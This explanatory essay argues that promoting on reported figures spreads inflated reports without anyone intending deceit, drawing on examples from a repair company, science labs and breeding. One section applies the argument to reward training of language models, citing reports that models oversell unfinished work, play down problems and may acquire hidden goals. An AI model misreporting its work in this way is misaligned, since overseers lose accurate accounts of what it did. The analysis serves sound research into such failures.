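# How selecting on reported results can produce deception that nobody intends

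## What does the argument claim?

Selection on reported results is the practice of promoting people, or expanding units, because the figures they report look good. It is common wherever the people who decide cannot inspect the work themselves. Social scientists have argued that the practice can spread misreporting through an organisation even when every member is sincere. More recently, AI safety researchers have made a similar argument about language models, which developers train by rewarding answers that look good to a judge. The result can be called intent-free deception, meaning misleading reports that persist because they mislead, though nobody intends them to. The name is disputable because many definitions of deception require an intention.

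Suppose a repair company has 100 branches, and every month each branch manager tells head office how many jobs the branch completed. The company has never defined "completed". Each branch has a few jobs that stall with the boiler running but a part or the final safety check missing. Most managers leave these out, but some count them because they sincerely believe a job is finished once the boiler runs. Head office has no inspectors. It ranks the managers by their figures and promotes those at the top.

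Suppose every branch finishes 50 jobs a month and leaves another five nearly finished. A strict manager reports 50 and a generous one reports 55. If head office promotes the ten managers with the highest figures, and at least ten count generously, every promotion goes to a generous counter. Real branches differ more, and a strict manager with an excellent month will still beat a generous one with a poor month. But between two managers who finish about the same number of jobs, the extra five decide who is promoted. The promoted managers then train the new ones, who learn from them what "completed" means. After some rounds, most of the company counts nearly finished jobs as completed, although nobody has reported a figure they believed was false.

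In this example, the outcome is what the branch actually achieved, 50 finished jobs, and the report is the figure of 55. Inflation is the amount by which a report is better than the outcome, whatever the cause, and here it is five jobs. The overseer is whoever or whatever judges the report and decides on promotion or reward, in this case head office.

### The argument in steps

1. Reports differ in inflation: some managers flatter the outcome more than others do.
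2. The overseer sees reports and does not see outcomes.
3. Good reports bring promotion.
4. Reporting habits pass from one manager to the next, through training, imitation or appointment.
5. Average inflation therefore rises from one generation of managers to the next.

Only step 5 is an inference. Steps 1 to 4 are empirical, and any of them may be false of a given company. To test them, one could give all 100 managers the same job sheets and compare their counts. One could also check whether head office ever calls customers, whether promotions follow the figures, and whether trainees count the way their trainers do.

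The inference also requires that generous counting not go together with bad work, a condition the list doesn't state. If the managers who add five stalled jobs also run branches that finish five fewer jobs, their reports match everyone else's and they gain nothing. The next section uses a little algebra to state this condition exactly.

Inflation builds up only if every step holds. If head office could count finished jobs itself, the same process would spread skill at finishing jobs, which is what the company wanted. If every new manager learned a fixed definition from a printed manual, habits would not pass on. The promoted group would still count more generously than average, but each new intake would start from the same place, so inflation would not accumulate. And if all managers counted alike, promotion could not select for generous counting.

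The steps follow the pattern of natural selection. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) applied Darwin's three conditions to research habits: the habits must vary, the variation must affect survival or reproduction, and it must be heritable. A laboratory "reproduces" when its students found their own laboratories, or when researchers elsewhere copy its methods because it is successful. Step 2, which is not one of Darwin's conditions, explains why the trait that spreads in an organisation can be a flattering way of counting instead of good work.

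### Selection, incentives and plans

Inflation can also rise because managers change their behaviour. A manager who gets a warm call from head office after every good month may begin to count stalled jobs as complete, perhaps without noticing. This is an incentive response, in which a person changes their behaviour to gain a reward, knowingly or not. Another manager has a plan to deceive. This manager knows that the boiler has failed its safety check, but enters it as complete and hopes that head office will believe the entry.

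Selection needs neither of these. It changes a population because the overseer keeps, promotes or copies some members more than others. Even if no manager ever changed how they counted, the company's average would still go up. Smaldino and McElreath give the example of giraffes, whose necks grew longer over the generations without any giraffe having to stretch, because long-necked animals got more of the food and left more offspring.

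Following the same managers for several years would help distinguish selection from incentive response. If each manager counts more generously than before, they are responding to incentives. If each counts as before and only the mix of managers has changed, the cause is selection. Selection should also take longer, because people have to leave and be replaced, whereas a new bonus can change behaviour within a month. The distinction also matters for remedies, because an appeal to honesty may well influence a manager who is lying but won't influence a sincere one, who already thinks the figure is honest.

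In real institutions, selection and deliberate cheating mix. Smaldino and McElreath note that a cheat may invent a trick that then spreads because it is rewarded, until well-meaning people use it as ordinary practice. They think most researchers are trying to do honest work, but they call the evidence on this insufficient. They also observe that scientists' common misunderstandings of statistics nearly all make a positive result more likely, whether or not it is true, and that misunderstandings that would damage a career are much rarer. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would self-serving reasoning by individuals, so the pattern cannot show how much each contributes.

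### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated his law that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. In the repair company, these problems would start when head office began promoting people based on the job count.

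Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks targeted the measures of money that had the steadiest relationship with national income. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that a 1970 study by Goodhart and Crockett had found the British relationship quite stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted, and the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In his own account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

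Goodhart explains the breakdown mainly by incentives, since people under a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. Campbell's phrase "corruption pressures" also suggests people who yield to pressure. The selection argument adds that a measure can become unreliable even when nobody changes their behaviour.

Part of this argument is already in the literature on Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant. One of them, "regressional" Goodhart, needs only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get a team that stands out more for height than for skill, even though no player has gamed the measure.

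The branch managers differ from the basketball players in two ways. First, a job count is a claim that head office believes, while height is not a claim about how well somebody plays. Second, managers pass on their habits, so the error can accumulate, whereas drafting tall players this year does not make next year's candidates taller.

*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, since a coach who knows the measure is imperfect can allow for that. However, if head office learns that reports run about four per cent too high and marks down all 100 by the same proportion, it gets a better estimate of the company's total output but still promotes the same ten people, because the ranking does not change.

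### Training by reward

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the model to imitate a huge body of existing text. Then they train it on tasks. The model produces an answer, an overseer gives the answer a score, called the reward, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters in small steps to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Repeating this over a great many tasks changes the model's policy, which is its probability of producing each possible output in a given situation.

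The overseer may be a person. A commenter on *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* describes raters at AI companies who read long transcripts and score them for correctness. People are slow and expensive, so developers also use a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings to predict what score an answer would get. For some tasks the overseer is an automatic test, such as a program that runs the model's code and checks the results. Developers can combine these kinds of overseer. In a simplified example from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 post by Alex Mallen, a coding model's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model.

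All of these overseers make mistakes. A tired rater misses an error on page 30. Tests can be wrong, and in Mallen's example a model gets more reward if its code passes the faulty tests as well as the correct ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. The reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself, and selecting on its scores will then produce longer answers that are no better.

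Training a model resembles promoting managers on their reported results. A model can answer the same task in many ways, and some answers make the work look better than it is. Suppose the model has left part of a task undone. One possible answer admits the gap and another presents the task as complete. A rater who cannot tell that the second answer is false will probably give it the higher score, as head office ranks 55 above 50, and gradient descent will then make answers like it more probable. The new parameters carry the habit into later tasks, much as a trainer's idea of "completed" carries over to new managers. This can happen even if the model has no notion of a rater and no aim of fooling one. The comparison is loose in one respect, because promotion selects among separate managers who come and go, while training changes how a single model tends to answer.

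### Where the argument came from

Campbell also described scientific theories as evolving through variation and selection, as did his fellow philosophers of science Karl Popper and David Hull. In 2016, Smaldino and McElreath extended that idea from theories to methods and connected it to Campbell's worry about indicators. They say the argument was not new. They added support for it from data and from a simulation of laboratories that never cheat.

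Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, approached the subject through the fear that a capable system might deceive on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* distinguished the length example from cases in which a policy "actively manipulates the proxy", and set those cases aside because the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. In March 2023 Nate Soares wrote in *Deep Deceptiveness* that deceptiveness "is not a simple property of thoughts". He argued that it is a fact about the world that deceiving people would serve a system's objectives, and that a system good at exploiting useful facts will exploit this one too. His argument shifts attention from the system's character to what behavior would be useful to it, but it still doesn't describe deception without intent, because he has in mind a system with objectives.

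Mallen's 2025 post is much closer to the selection argument. It treats training as a process that strengthens or weakens patterns of computation inside a model according to the behaviour they cause. Very different patterns can earn the same reward, including a drive to get reward, a hidden long-term goal that makes reward useful for now, and a patchwork of narrow habits with no overall aim. Step 1 can also fail in machines, as it can in companies. According to the post, many current models probably finish training without certain cheats that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them.

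In April 2026 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt published observations that bear on the theory. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws mostly on his own work with two Anthropic models, describes systems that oversell unfinished work and play down problems, above all on tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt doubts that this is intentional sabotage. He suspects a collection of learned habits, and thinks the main cause is how developers grade such tasks. In a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader compared this to hiring and promotion, where people also gain by seeming more competent than they are. Another thought Greenblatt was too lenient, because everything he described would fit equally well with models doing their best to produce whatever training would have rewarded. Both explanations predict the same flattering write-ups on the graded tasks,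 so distinguishing them would require a different situation, such as one where the flattering answer no longer earns the reward.

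## Why does promoting on reports favour inflated reports?

A high report can come from good work or from generous counting, so the managers head office promotes will usually be above average in both. A formula from animal breeding shows how far above average they will be, based on how much managers differ in each.

### How far the promoted managers stand above average

Write q for the outcome (the letter is short for quality), b for inflation and r for the report:

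r = q + b

In the repair company, all of these are measured in jobs per month. Head office promotes a fixed share of the managers, choosing those with the highest r. The selection differential on inflation, S(b), is the average inflation of the promoted managers minus the average inflation of all the candidates.

The derivation uses the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average, and the variance (Var), which is the square of the SD. It also uses the covariance (Cov) of two quantities, which is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be low when the other is high.

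The promoted managers' average report is higher than the average for all managers by S(r) = i × SD(r), where SD(r) is the standard deviation of reports and i is what breeders call the selection intensity. If reports follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), i depends only on the share promoted. The table in Groen Kennisnet's *From selected proportion to selection intensity* gives 1.755 for the top 10 per cent and 2.665 for the top 1 per cent. These values assume a large population, and with only 100 managers i is slightly lower.

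Next, work out how much of a high report is inflation, on average. If b and r are jointly normal, average inflation rises with the report along a straight line whose slope is Cov(b, r) / Var(r). With a slope of 0.2, managers who report ten jobs more than average have, on average, two jobs more inflation. Multiplying the lead in reports by this slope gives the lead in inflation:

S(b) = i × Cov(b, r) / SD(r)

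The same steps with q in place of b give the lead in outcomes, and the two leads add up to the lead in reports.

Since the report includes the inflation, Cov(b, r) equals Var(b) + Cov(b, q). The first term is positive whenever managers differ in inflation. The second is negative if managers who count generously tend to do worse work. Promotion favours inflation as long as the sum is positive. This is the precise version of the condition that generous counting must not go together with bad work, and it allows some association between them. For example, if the standard deviation of outcomes is twice that of inflation, promotion favours inflation as long as the correlation between outcomes and inflation (their covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1) is above −0.5.

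Suppose outcomes and inflation are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 jobs. Variances of independent quantities add, so SD(r) is the square root of 100 + 25, or about 11.2. If head office promotes the top 10 per cent, the promoted managers' lead in inflation is S(b) = 1.755 × 25 / 11.2, or 3.9 jobs. Their lead in outcomes is 1.755 × 100 / 11.2, or 15.7 jobs. They appear to be 19.6 jobs better than average, but about a fifth of that lead comes from inflation.

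The first row below repeats this case. The others change the spreads or the correlation and still promote the top 10 per cent.

| SD of outcomes | SD of inflation | Correlation | Lead in reports | Lead in outcomes | Lead in inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 19.6 | 15.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 19.6 | 3.9 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.5 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0 |

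Swapping the spreads makes four fifths of the lead false but leaves the distribution of reports unchanged, so head office cannot tell from the reports alone which of the two companies it is running.

The formula does not include the average level of inflation, because adding the same number to every report leaves the ranking unchanged. When outcomes and inflation are normally distributed, a stricter cut does not reduce the share of the lead that comes from inflation. Promoting only the top 1 per cent raises the lead in outcomes to 23.8 jobs and the lead in inflation to 6.0, so inflation still makes up a fifth of the total lead in reports.

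### What the next intake inherits

So far nothing has spread. Head office has picked out a group of managers who count more generously than average, and whether the company changes depends on what they teach. Breeders face the same question when they choose the heaviest animals as parents, and they answer it with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

Here S is the selection differential, R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, and h², the heritability, is the fraction of the parents' lead that reaches the offspring. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) describes the equation as combining how much selection changes a trait within a generation with how much of that change carries over to the next.

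If the promoted managers train the whole next intake, and trainees pick up half of their trainers' lead in each trait, average inflation rises by half of 3.9, or about 2 jobs, each round. Average outcomes rise by half of 15.7, or about 8 jobs. With these numbers, promoting on reports mostly spreads good work, and the growing inflation is a side effect that head office might accept.

The breeder's equation is a special case of a more general one, published by George Price in the 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from little more than definitions:

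w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

In the company, z is a manager's inflation, w is the number of trainees the manager has, and a bar marks an average over all managers. Δz̄ on the left is the change in average inflation from the old managers to the new. Δz on the right is the average inflation of a manager's trainees minus the manager's own. E is an average over all managers, in which those who train nobody count as zero.

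The covariance term is the effect of selection. If each promoted manager trains ten people and nobody else trains any, w̄ is 1 and this term equals the selection differential, 3.9. The last term covers everything else that happens between trainer and trainee, including responses to incentives. If trainees keep only half of their trainers' lead, the last term is −2.0 and inflation rises by about 2 jobs, as before. If a new bonus also led every trainee to count one extra job, the last term would be −1.0, inflation would rise by about 3 jobs, and the selection term would still be 3.9.

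Price wrote that his mathematics applies "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general", so it applies directly to managers, and a similar covariance appears when developers train a language model by reward. Critics whom Frank quotes call the equation a tautology. Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations that can be linked in this way, and says he was the first to call it a mathematical tautology. He defends it as a way of separating selection from everything else. But an identity can't forecast, and the general form of the equation doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds, because it gives the new average but not the new spread.

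That gap affects the claim that inflation rises by 2 jobs "a round". Inflation will keep rising by that amount only if the spreads stay constant, so each intake must bring in new differences. If each trainee instead exactly copied one promoted manager's outcome and inflation, promoting the top tenth of this intake would be the same as promoting the top hundredth of the original managers. After two rounds of promotion, inflation would be 6.0 jobs above its starting point, compared with 7.8 if the spreads had stayed constant. Each further round would add less.

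A positive selection differential can also have no effect on the next generation. Hajduk and colleagues studied superb fairy-wrens in Canberra, using weights and family trees for 3,808 nestlings from 26 breeding seasons. About 40 per cent of young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive. Weight was partly heritable, so the breeder's equation would predict heavier birds over time, yet earlier work on the same population had found no change in average weight. Selection measured on the birds' actual weights was clearly positive, at 0.108, but selection measured on the genetic part of weight was −0.025, with an interval that included zero. Weight and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that something about the time of hatching affected both.

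The same thing could happen in a company. Suppose a fast-growing region has many senior vacancies and a backlog of stalled jobs, and the backlog makes its managers' counts more generous than usual. Promoted managers would then show high inflation, but the region would have caused it, and they would not necessarily teach it elsewhere. A researcher who found that promoted managers had inflated reports would have shown that S(b) is positive, but would still have to measure inheritance separately. The breeder's equation works best where the trait itself decides who breeds, as on a farm. A strict ranking by reports comes fairly close to this, because inflation raises a manager's rank.

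### When inflation grows faster than outcomes

In the example, outcomes rise four times as fast as inflation. If the two are independent, the ratio of their growth rates equals the ratio of their h² × Var values. Because outcomes have four times the variance, inflation would grow faster only if trainees picked up generous counting more than four times as faithfully as good work. This can easily happen where outcomes depend on luck.

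One branch serves an estate with new boilers, and another serves a district with old ones and no spare parts. If all the differences in outcomes came from such local luck, the promoted managers would still lead by 15.7 jobs when head office chose them, but they couldn't teach others what produced that lead, so the average outcome would not change. Inflation would still rise by 2 jobs a round because it is a habit and can be taught. After ten rounds, the average report would be 20 jobs higher with no more boilers repaired.

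Using a longer record, the usual remedy for luck, strengthens the selection for inflated reports. If luck changes from month to month, averaging each manager's reports over a year cuts the variance due to luck from 100 to about 8, but leaves the effect of the manager's counting habit unchanged. SD(r) falls from 11.2 to 5.8, and the promoted managers' lead in inflation rises from 3.9 jobs to 7.6. If skill varies, averaging makes skilled managers and generous counters easier to find in the same proportion.

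Outcomes can also reach a limit. In the original example, five rounds of promotion would raise the average branch from 50 finished jobs a month to 89, which the same staff could hardly manage. As more branches approach the most a team can do, their outcomes differ less. Suppose the standard deviation of outcomes falls from 10 to 2 while that of inflation stays at 5. The top tenth's apparent lead then consists of 1.3 jobs in outcomes and 8.1 in inflation, so 86 per cent of it is false. A company that had seen promoting on figures spread good work for a decade could keep doing it after the same rule had begun to select mainly for generous counting.

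Inflation may also have a fatter tail than outcomes, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. Suppose 99 managers in 100 do not inflate at all, and one in 100 overstates by 50 jobs, perhaps because they believe every visit counts as a completed job. The standard deviation of inflation is still about 5. In a company of 10,000 managers, 100 overstate, and practically all of them are in the top 1,000 by report. The other 900 report accurately and are very good, so the top 1,000 still finish about 16 more jobs each, on average, than managers overall. Head office gets much worse managers if it selects only the top 100, because about 95 of those overstate. The top 100 finish fewer than three more jobs each, on average, than managers overall, compared with 24 more if inflation were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

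### Why the very top can be less able than the next tier

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found a similar result in 2012 in a model with no misreporting. In their model, past success makes further success more likely, as when customers choose a product because it is already popular. The strength of this feedback varies between settings, and the person judging the results doesn't know it in any given case. Their later paper *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* explains that an extreme result suggests the feedback was strong, and that strong feedback makes the result a poor guide to quality.

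In a simple example, half of all managers are good and have a 60 per cent chance of meeting a monthly target, while the other half are weak and have a 40 per cent chance. In half the districts, each month's result is independent of the others. In the rest, customers follow the crowd, so the first month's result repeats for the remaining nine. A manager who met the target in eight months out of ten must have worked in an independent district and has a 92 per cent chance of being good. A manager who met it in all ten has only a 60 per cent chance, because nearly all perfect records come from districts where the first month's result repeated, and these records provide little more evidence than a single month.

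This result depends on head office not knowing which districts had strong feedback. If it knew, it could compare managers within each kind of district, and a higher score would again mean a better manager. Denrell and Liu acknowledge this limit. In a later paper, they found that unequal resources can produce a similar result even when everyone knows the feedback is strong. If a few products receive most of the support, a moderately successful product may be a poor one that had that support, while a slightly less successful product may be a good one that didn't. In their data on action and adventure films, average audience ratings rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again at the highest sales. Ratings for dramas, which open in fewer cinemas, did not dip in this way.

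The 2012 argument about luck also applies to inflation if branches use different counting rules and head office does not know this. An extraordinary figure is then evidence of a loose rule as well as of good work, and beyond some point it may be stronger evidence of the loose rule.

In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) used a simple model to examine a further problem raised by repeated selection. A firm's performance is its skill, either 1 or 0, plus a random term for luck. In their simulations 50 firms compete, and in each period new firms, half of them skilled, replace the worst-performing 10 per cent. They ran each version 10,000 times and tracked the share of skilled firms over 100 periods.

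When each firm drew its luck once, on entry, and kept it, the result depended on how luck was distributed. With a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms rose throughout. With a very long-tailed distribution, the share rose at first, then fell, and ended near 50 per cent, where it had started. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. When firms drew new luck every period, the share rose under both distributions, and the researchers proved that it does so for any continuous distribution.

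Suppose a firm needs a performance above 3 to survive. If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a skilled firm is about 17 times as likely to clear the bar as an unskilled one, because it needs luck above 2 rather than above 3. Under the long-tailed distribution in the simulations, survivors may eventually face a bar of 100. A skilled firm then needs luck above 99, which is only about 1 per cent more likely than luck above 100, so clearing the bar is almost no evidence of skill. The early rounds removed many unskilled firms, but those that remain are extremely lucky, and as the bar rises further it removes skilled firms whose luck was merely good. Average performance keeps rising, so an observer who sees only performance has no sign that skill is falling.

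Denrell and colleagues list four conditions for this decline in the share of skilled firms: luck has a long enough tail, skill has a limited effect on performance, performance persists from period to period, and the bar for survival rises because firms must beat each other to survive. If the bar is fixed, the share never falls. They suggest that academic careers may meet these conditions, since citations have a long tail and accumulate, and universities promote people by comparing them with their peers. Sprinting doesn't, because nobody who normally runs 100 metres in 15 seconds will run it in under 10 by luck.

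Inflation meets some of these conditions more easily than luck does. A counting habit persists by its nature, while luck persists only where something preserves it. Organisations may also preserve an early advantage. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) shows that even when noise swamps differences in ability, an optimally designed selection process favours whoever performed well early on, so early luck persists. A manager whose first reports were flattering would presumably get the same advantage. Ranking managers against each other supplies the rising bar. The long tail is more doubtful. A branch with six engineers cannot report 5,000 jobs a month without head office questioning it, so the tail of inflation is short where implausible figures attract attention. It may be longer where nobody knows what a plausible figure would be.

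The 2017 model also differs from the repair company in what newcomers can learn. In one version, newcomers copy the skill level of survivors with some probability. The share of skilled firms still fell eventually when this probability was 0.7 or 0.9, and stopped falling only when it was 1. But newcomers in the model cannot copy luck, and each draws their own. In the company, trainees can copy a generous way of counting, so the error itself can accumulate. Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories include this kind of copying.

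### What breaks the argument

The argument fails if differences in inflation between managers do not last. Suppose managers sometimes count a stalled job as finished and sometimes leave it out, with no settled habit. Those promoted will still have inflated their reports more than average in the month of the decision, because that helped them get promoted. The next month their inflation will fall back to the average, and they will have no habit to teach. Repeating the job-sheet test after a few months would show whether the differences between managers last.

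Without inheritance, the damage also doesn't grow. If all trainees learn from the printed manual, h² for inflation is zero and the damage stays at 3.9 jobs among the promoted managers. That could still matter if those managers use their own figures to make decisions.

Finally, the argument fails if head office checks every report fully and so selects on the true outcome, q. Selection then leaves average inflation unchanged if inflation is independent of outcomes. If the best repairers are also generous counters, selecting on q will still favour generous counting, though a company that knows the true outcomes has less reason to mind. Most real audits check only some reports or correct only part of the inflation. If head office removed half of every manager's inflation before ranking, the promoted group's lead in inflation in the original example would fall from 3.9 jobs to 2.1.

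## Can selection alone spoil honest work?

The algebra follows one round of promotion at a time and takes the differences between managers as given. To see what many rounds would do, Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 research laboratories over a million rounds, with differences between the labs arising within the simulation. Most of what the labs publish ends up false, even though the simulated researchers never cheat and each lab keeps the methods it started with until it closes.

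Here the report is the number of findings a lab publishes, the outcome is how many of them are true, and inflation is how many are false. A rule that counts publications takes the place of head office.

### How the simulated labs work

In each round, a lab may test a new hypothesis. One hypothesis in ten is true. Journals print every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Each printed finding earns the lab one point.

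Two numbers describe a lab's methods. Power, W, is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is true. It covers the whole process from design to write-up, so it is broader than the power of a statistical test. Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for the care that keeps false hypotheses from passing. Together they fix the false-positive rate α, the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

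α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

A lab can get perfect power simply by declaring every hypothesis true, but then all the false ones pass too, so the formula gives a false positive rate (α) of 1 when power (W) is 1, at any level of effort (e). At lower power, more effort reduces false positives but takes time, which makes the lab less likely to start a study in a given round. That probability is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), which is 1 at effort 1 and 0.625 at effort 75.

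At the end of each round, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, picks the one with the most points, and opens a new lab with a copy of that lab's methods. One time in 100, the copied effort shifts up or down by about a point, and the copied power can shift in the same way by about 0.01.

All labs start with power 0.8 and effort 75, so α = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.8 / 16 = 0.05, the usual standard in much of science. Suppose they test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. They get positive results for 80 of the true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones. So 45 of the 125 published findings, or 36 per cent, are false before any selection, because true hypotheses are rare.

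### What happens when effort falls

The table applies the same formulas to labs that put in less effort. It gives the expected results for one lab over 100 rounds, which is about as long as a lab lasts, with power still at 0.8 and no replications.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
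| 15 | 0.20 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

A lab at the lowest effort publishes nearly nine times as much as one at effort 75. Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8, let effort change through copying, and averaged the results of 50 runs. Smaldino recounts in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that effort fell to its minimum. The field therefore ended up in the bottom row.

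In another set of runs, they fixed effort and let power change. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1. Every study then gave a positive result, and nine in ten of those findings were false, the same proportion as among the hypotheses tested. They also proved that this must happen if nothing limits power, because a lab with higher power always gets more positive results. They call the case unrealistic, since no real lab could get away with confirming every hypothesis.

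Lowering effort from 75 to 74 yields only about 0.6 per cent more publications, which no researcher would notice. But the simulation runs for a million rounds, or some 10,000 lifetimes of a lab, and such small advantages add up over that time. Because it runs for so long, it cannot be used to estimate how many years such a decline would take in a real field.

The careless labs in the table also make more true discoveries, because they run more studies and lose no power. In the terms of the last section, outcomes and inflation rise together, which is when inflation spreads most easily. Sloppier work would normally miss more true effects as well. Smaldino and McElreath admit that assuming no loss of power looks odd for this reason, but they argue that researchers can keep up their rate of positive results by adjusting the analysis after seeing the data.

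### Why replication didn't stop the decline

The obvious check is replication, in which a lab repeats a published study to see whether the result holds. Smaldino and McElreath made replication attractive in their model by having journals publish every attempt, whatever the result, and giving the lab half a point for each. The lab that published the original finding had earned one point for it. That lab gained another tenth of a point if the finding replicated and lost 100 points if it didn't.

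When they fixed the share of replications at a quarter or a half of all studies, effort fell more slowly but still reached the minimum. To find out why, they ran a simpler version without copying, in which half the labs had effort 75 and half had effort 15. With enough replication, the careful labs could earn more on average, but, as Smaldino wrote for SPSP, "the fittest labs were always those exerting low effort". A lab at effort 15 earns about 20 points from new findings in its lifetime, so one failed replication ends its chance of a top score, but some careless labs have no failures and easily outscore the careful ones. In the full model, each new lab copies the best of ten, so the average matters little.

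The size of the literature probably also protected careless labs. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) describes a related model, with a formula for a lab's success in which being replicated matters less as the number of published results per lab grows. In the 2016 simulation, the literature could grow to a million results, or 10,000 per lab, and replicators chose their targets at random, so most labs would have closed before anyone re-tested their findings. A field that re-tested new findings promptly would catch more careless labs, so the result for a 50 per cent replication rate does not show the limit of what replication can do.

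The penalty was much harsher than real ones. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average loss of 14 per cent of citations over 14 years. Real researchers also rarely face a penalty. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of psychology studies are ever replicated.

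One of their results turned out to be wrong. In a further set of runs, labs began with a replication rate of 1 per cent and passed on their own rate, which seemed to creep up to about 8 per cent while effort collapsed. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a new version of the program, which Kohrt wrote from the published description without first seeing the original code. The new version reproduced the other results but not this one. The original program had used the starting rate of 1 per cent for every lab, so a lab's own rate did not affect its success.

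With the error fixed, replication rose to nearly 100 per cent of studies after about 730,000 rounds and then fell again. It rose because, at effort 75, a replication always earns 0.5 points, while a study of a new hypothesis produces a publishable finding one time in eight and so earns 0.125 on average. At minimum effort, the new study is the better choice, earning 0.68 points on average, leaving aside penalties. Effort declined even while replication was rising, because quick replications earned points faster than careful ones. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) corrected their paper and kept its conclusion, which the corrected runs support. The runs also show more generally that rewarding people for doing checks, regardless of how well they do them, selects for careless checking.

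### The record of statistical power

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in published research. They used statistical power in the ordinary sense, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Power depends largely on how many people a study includes, so in the simulation it corresponds more closely to effort than to W. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned that studies in his field had far too little power, and methodologists have repeated the warning ever since.

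"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) compiles 44 reviews of the statistical power of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect, in which two groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, was 0.24, so such studies miss about three in four small effects. Power showed no trend over the period.

If participants are a lab's main expense, it can publish more by running small studies, without anyone being dishonest, even though each study is less likely to produce a positive result. To detect a small effect with power 0.24, a researcher needs about 80 people in each of two groups. Power of 0.8 requires about 390 per group, as many people as five small studies. If one hypothesis in ten is true and tests have a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the large study has a 12.5 per cent chance of a positive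 result, while the five small ones will produce 0.35 positive results on average, nearly three times as many. But 65 per cent of the positive results from small studies will be false, compared with 36 per cent of those from large ones.

The flat record of statistical power is consistent with this account, but also with others. Effort declines in the simulation, while power in the record stays level. Selection may have pushed power as low as it would go before 1960, or it may have cancelled out the effect of the warnings. Studies may also have stayed small for reasons unrelated to selection, because participants are expensive and few researchers learned to calculate power. Smaldino and McElreath call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive. The simulation shows that selection would be enough to ruin honest work under its assumptions. Showing that this happened in psychology would require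 evidence that labs with weak methods had more successors, and that the successors kept those methods.

### What changed after 2010

Around 2012, failures to replicate well-known results set off the replication crisis in psychology. Journals and researchers began to demand larger samples, and some researchers began to preregister their studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

Early figures showed no improvement in power. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, examined 3,801 recent papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience and found a median power of 12 per cent for small effects. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, found a rise in test results extracted by computer from 35,515 psychology papers published between 1975 and 2017. Average power for small effects was 23 per cent over the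 whole period, almost the same as in the 44 reviews, but it climbed after 2010 and reached 31 per cent in 2017. Signs of selective publication hardly declined. The program could not separate a paper's main tests from minor ones, so the trend is more reliable than the levels.

The improvement appears to have continued. P. C. Bogdan analysed 240,000 papers from 2004 to 2024 and reports the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*. In every branch of psychology, fewer results now only just reach statistical significance, the conventional threshold for counting a result as positive. The median sample in social psychology rose from between 80 and 100 people to about 250. With two equal groups, that would raise the power to detect a small effect from about 16 per cent to about 35 per cent, still well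 below the recommended 80 per cent.

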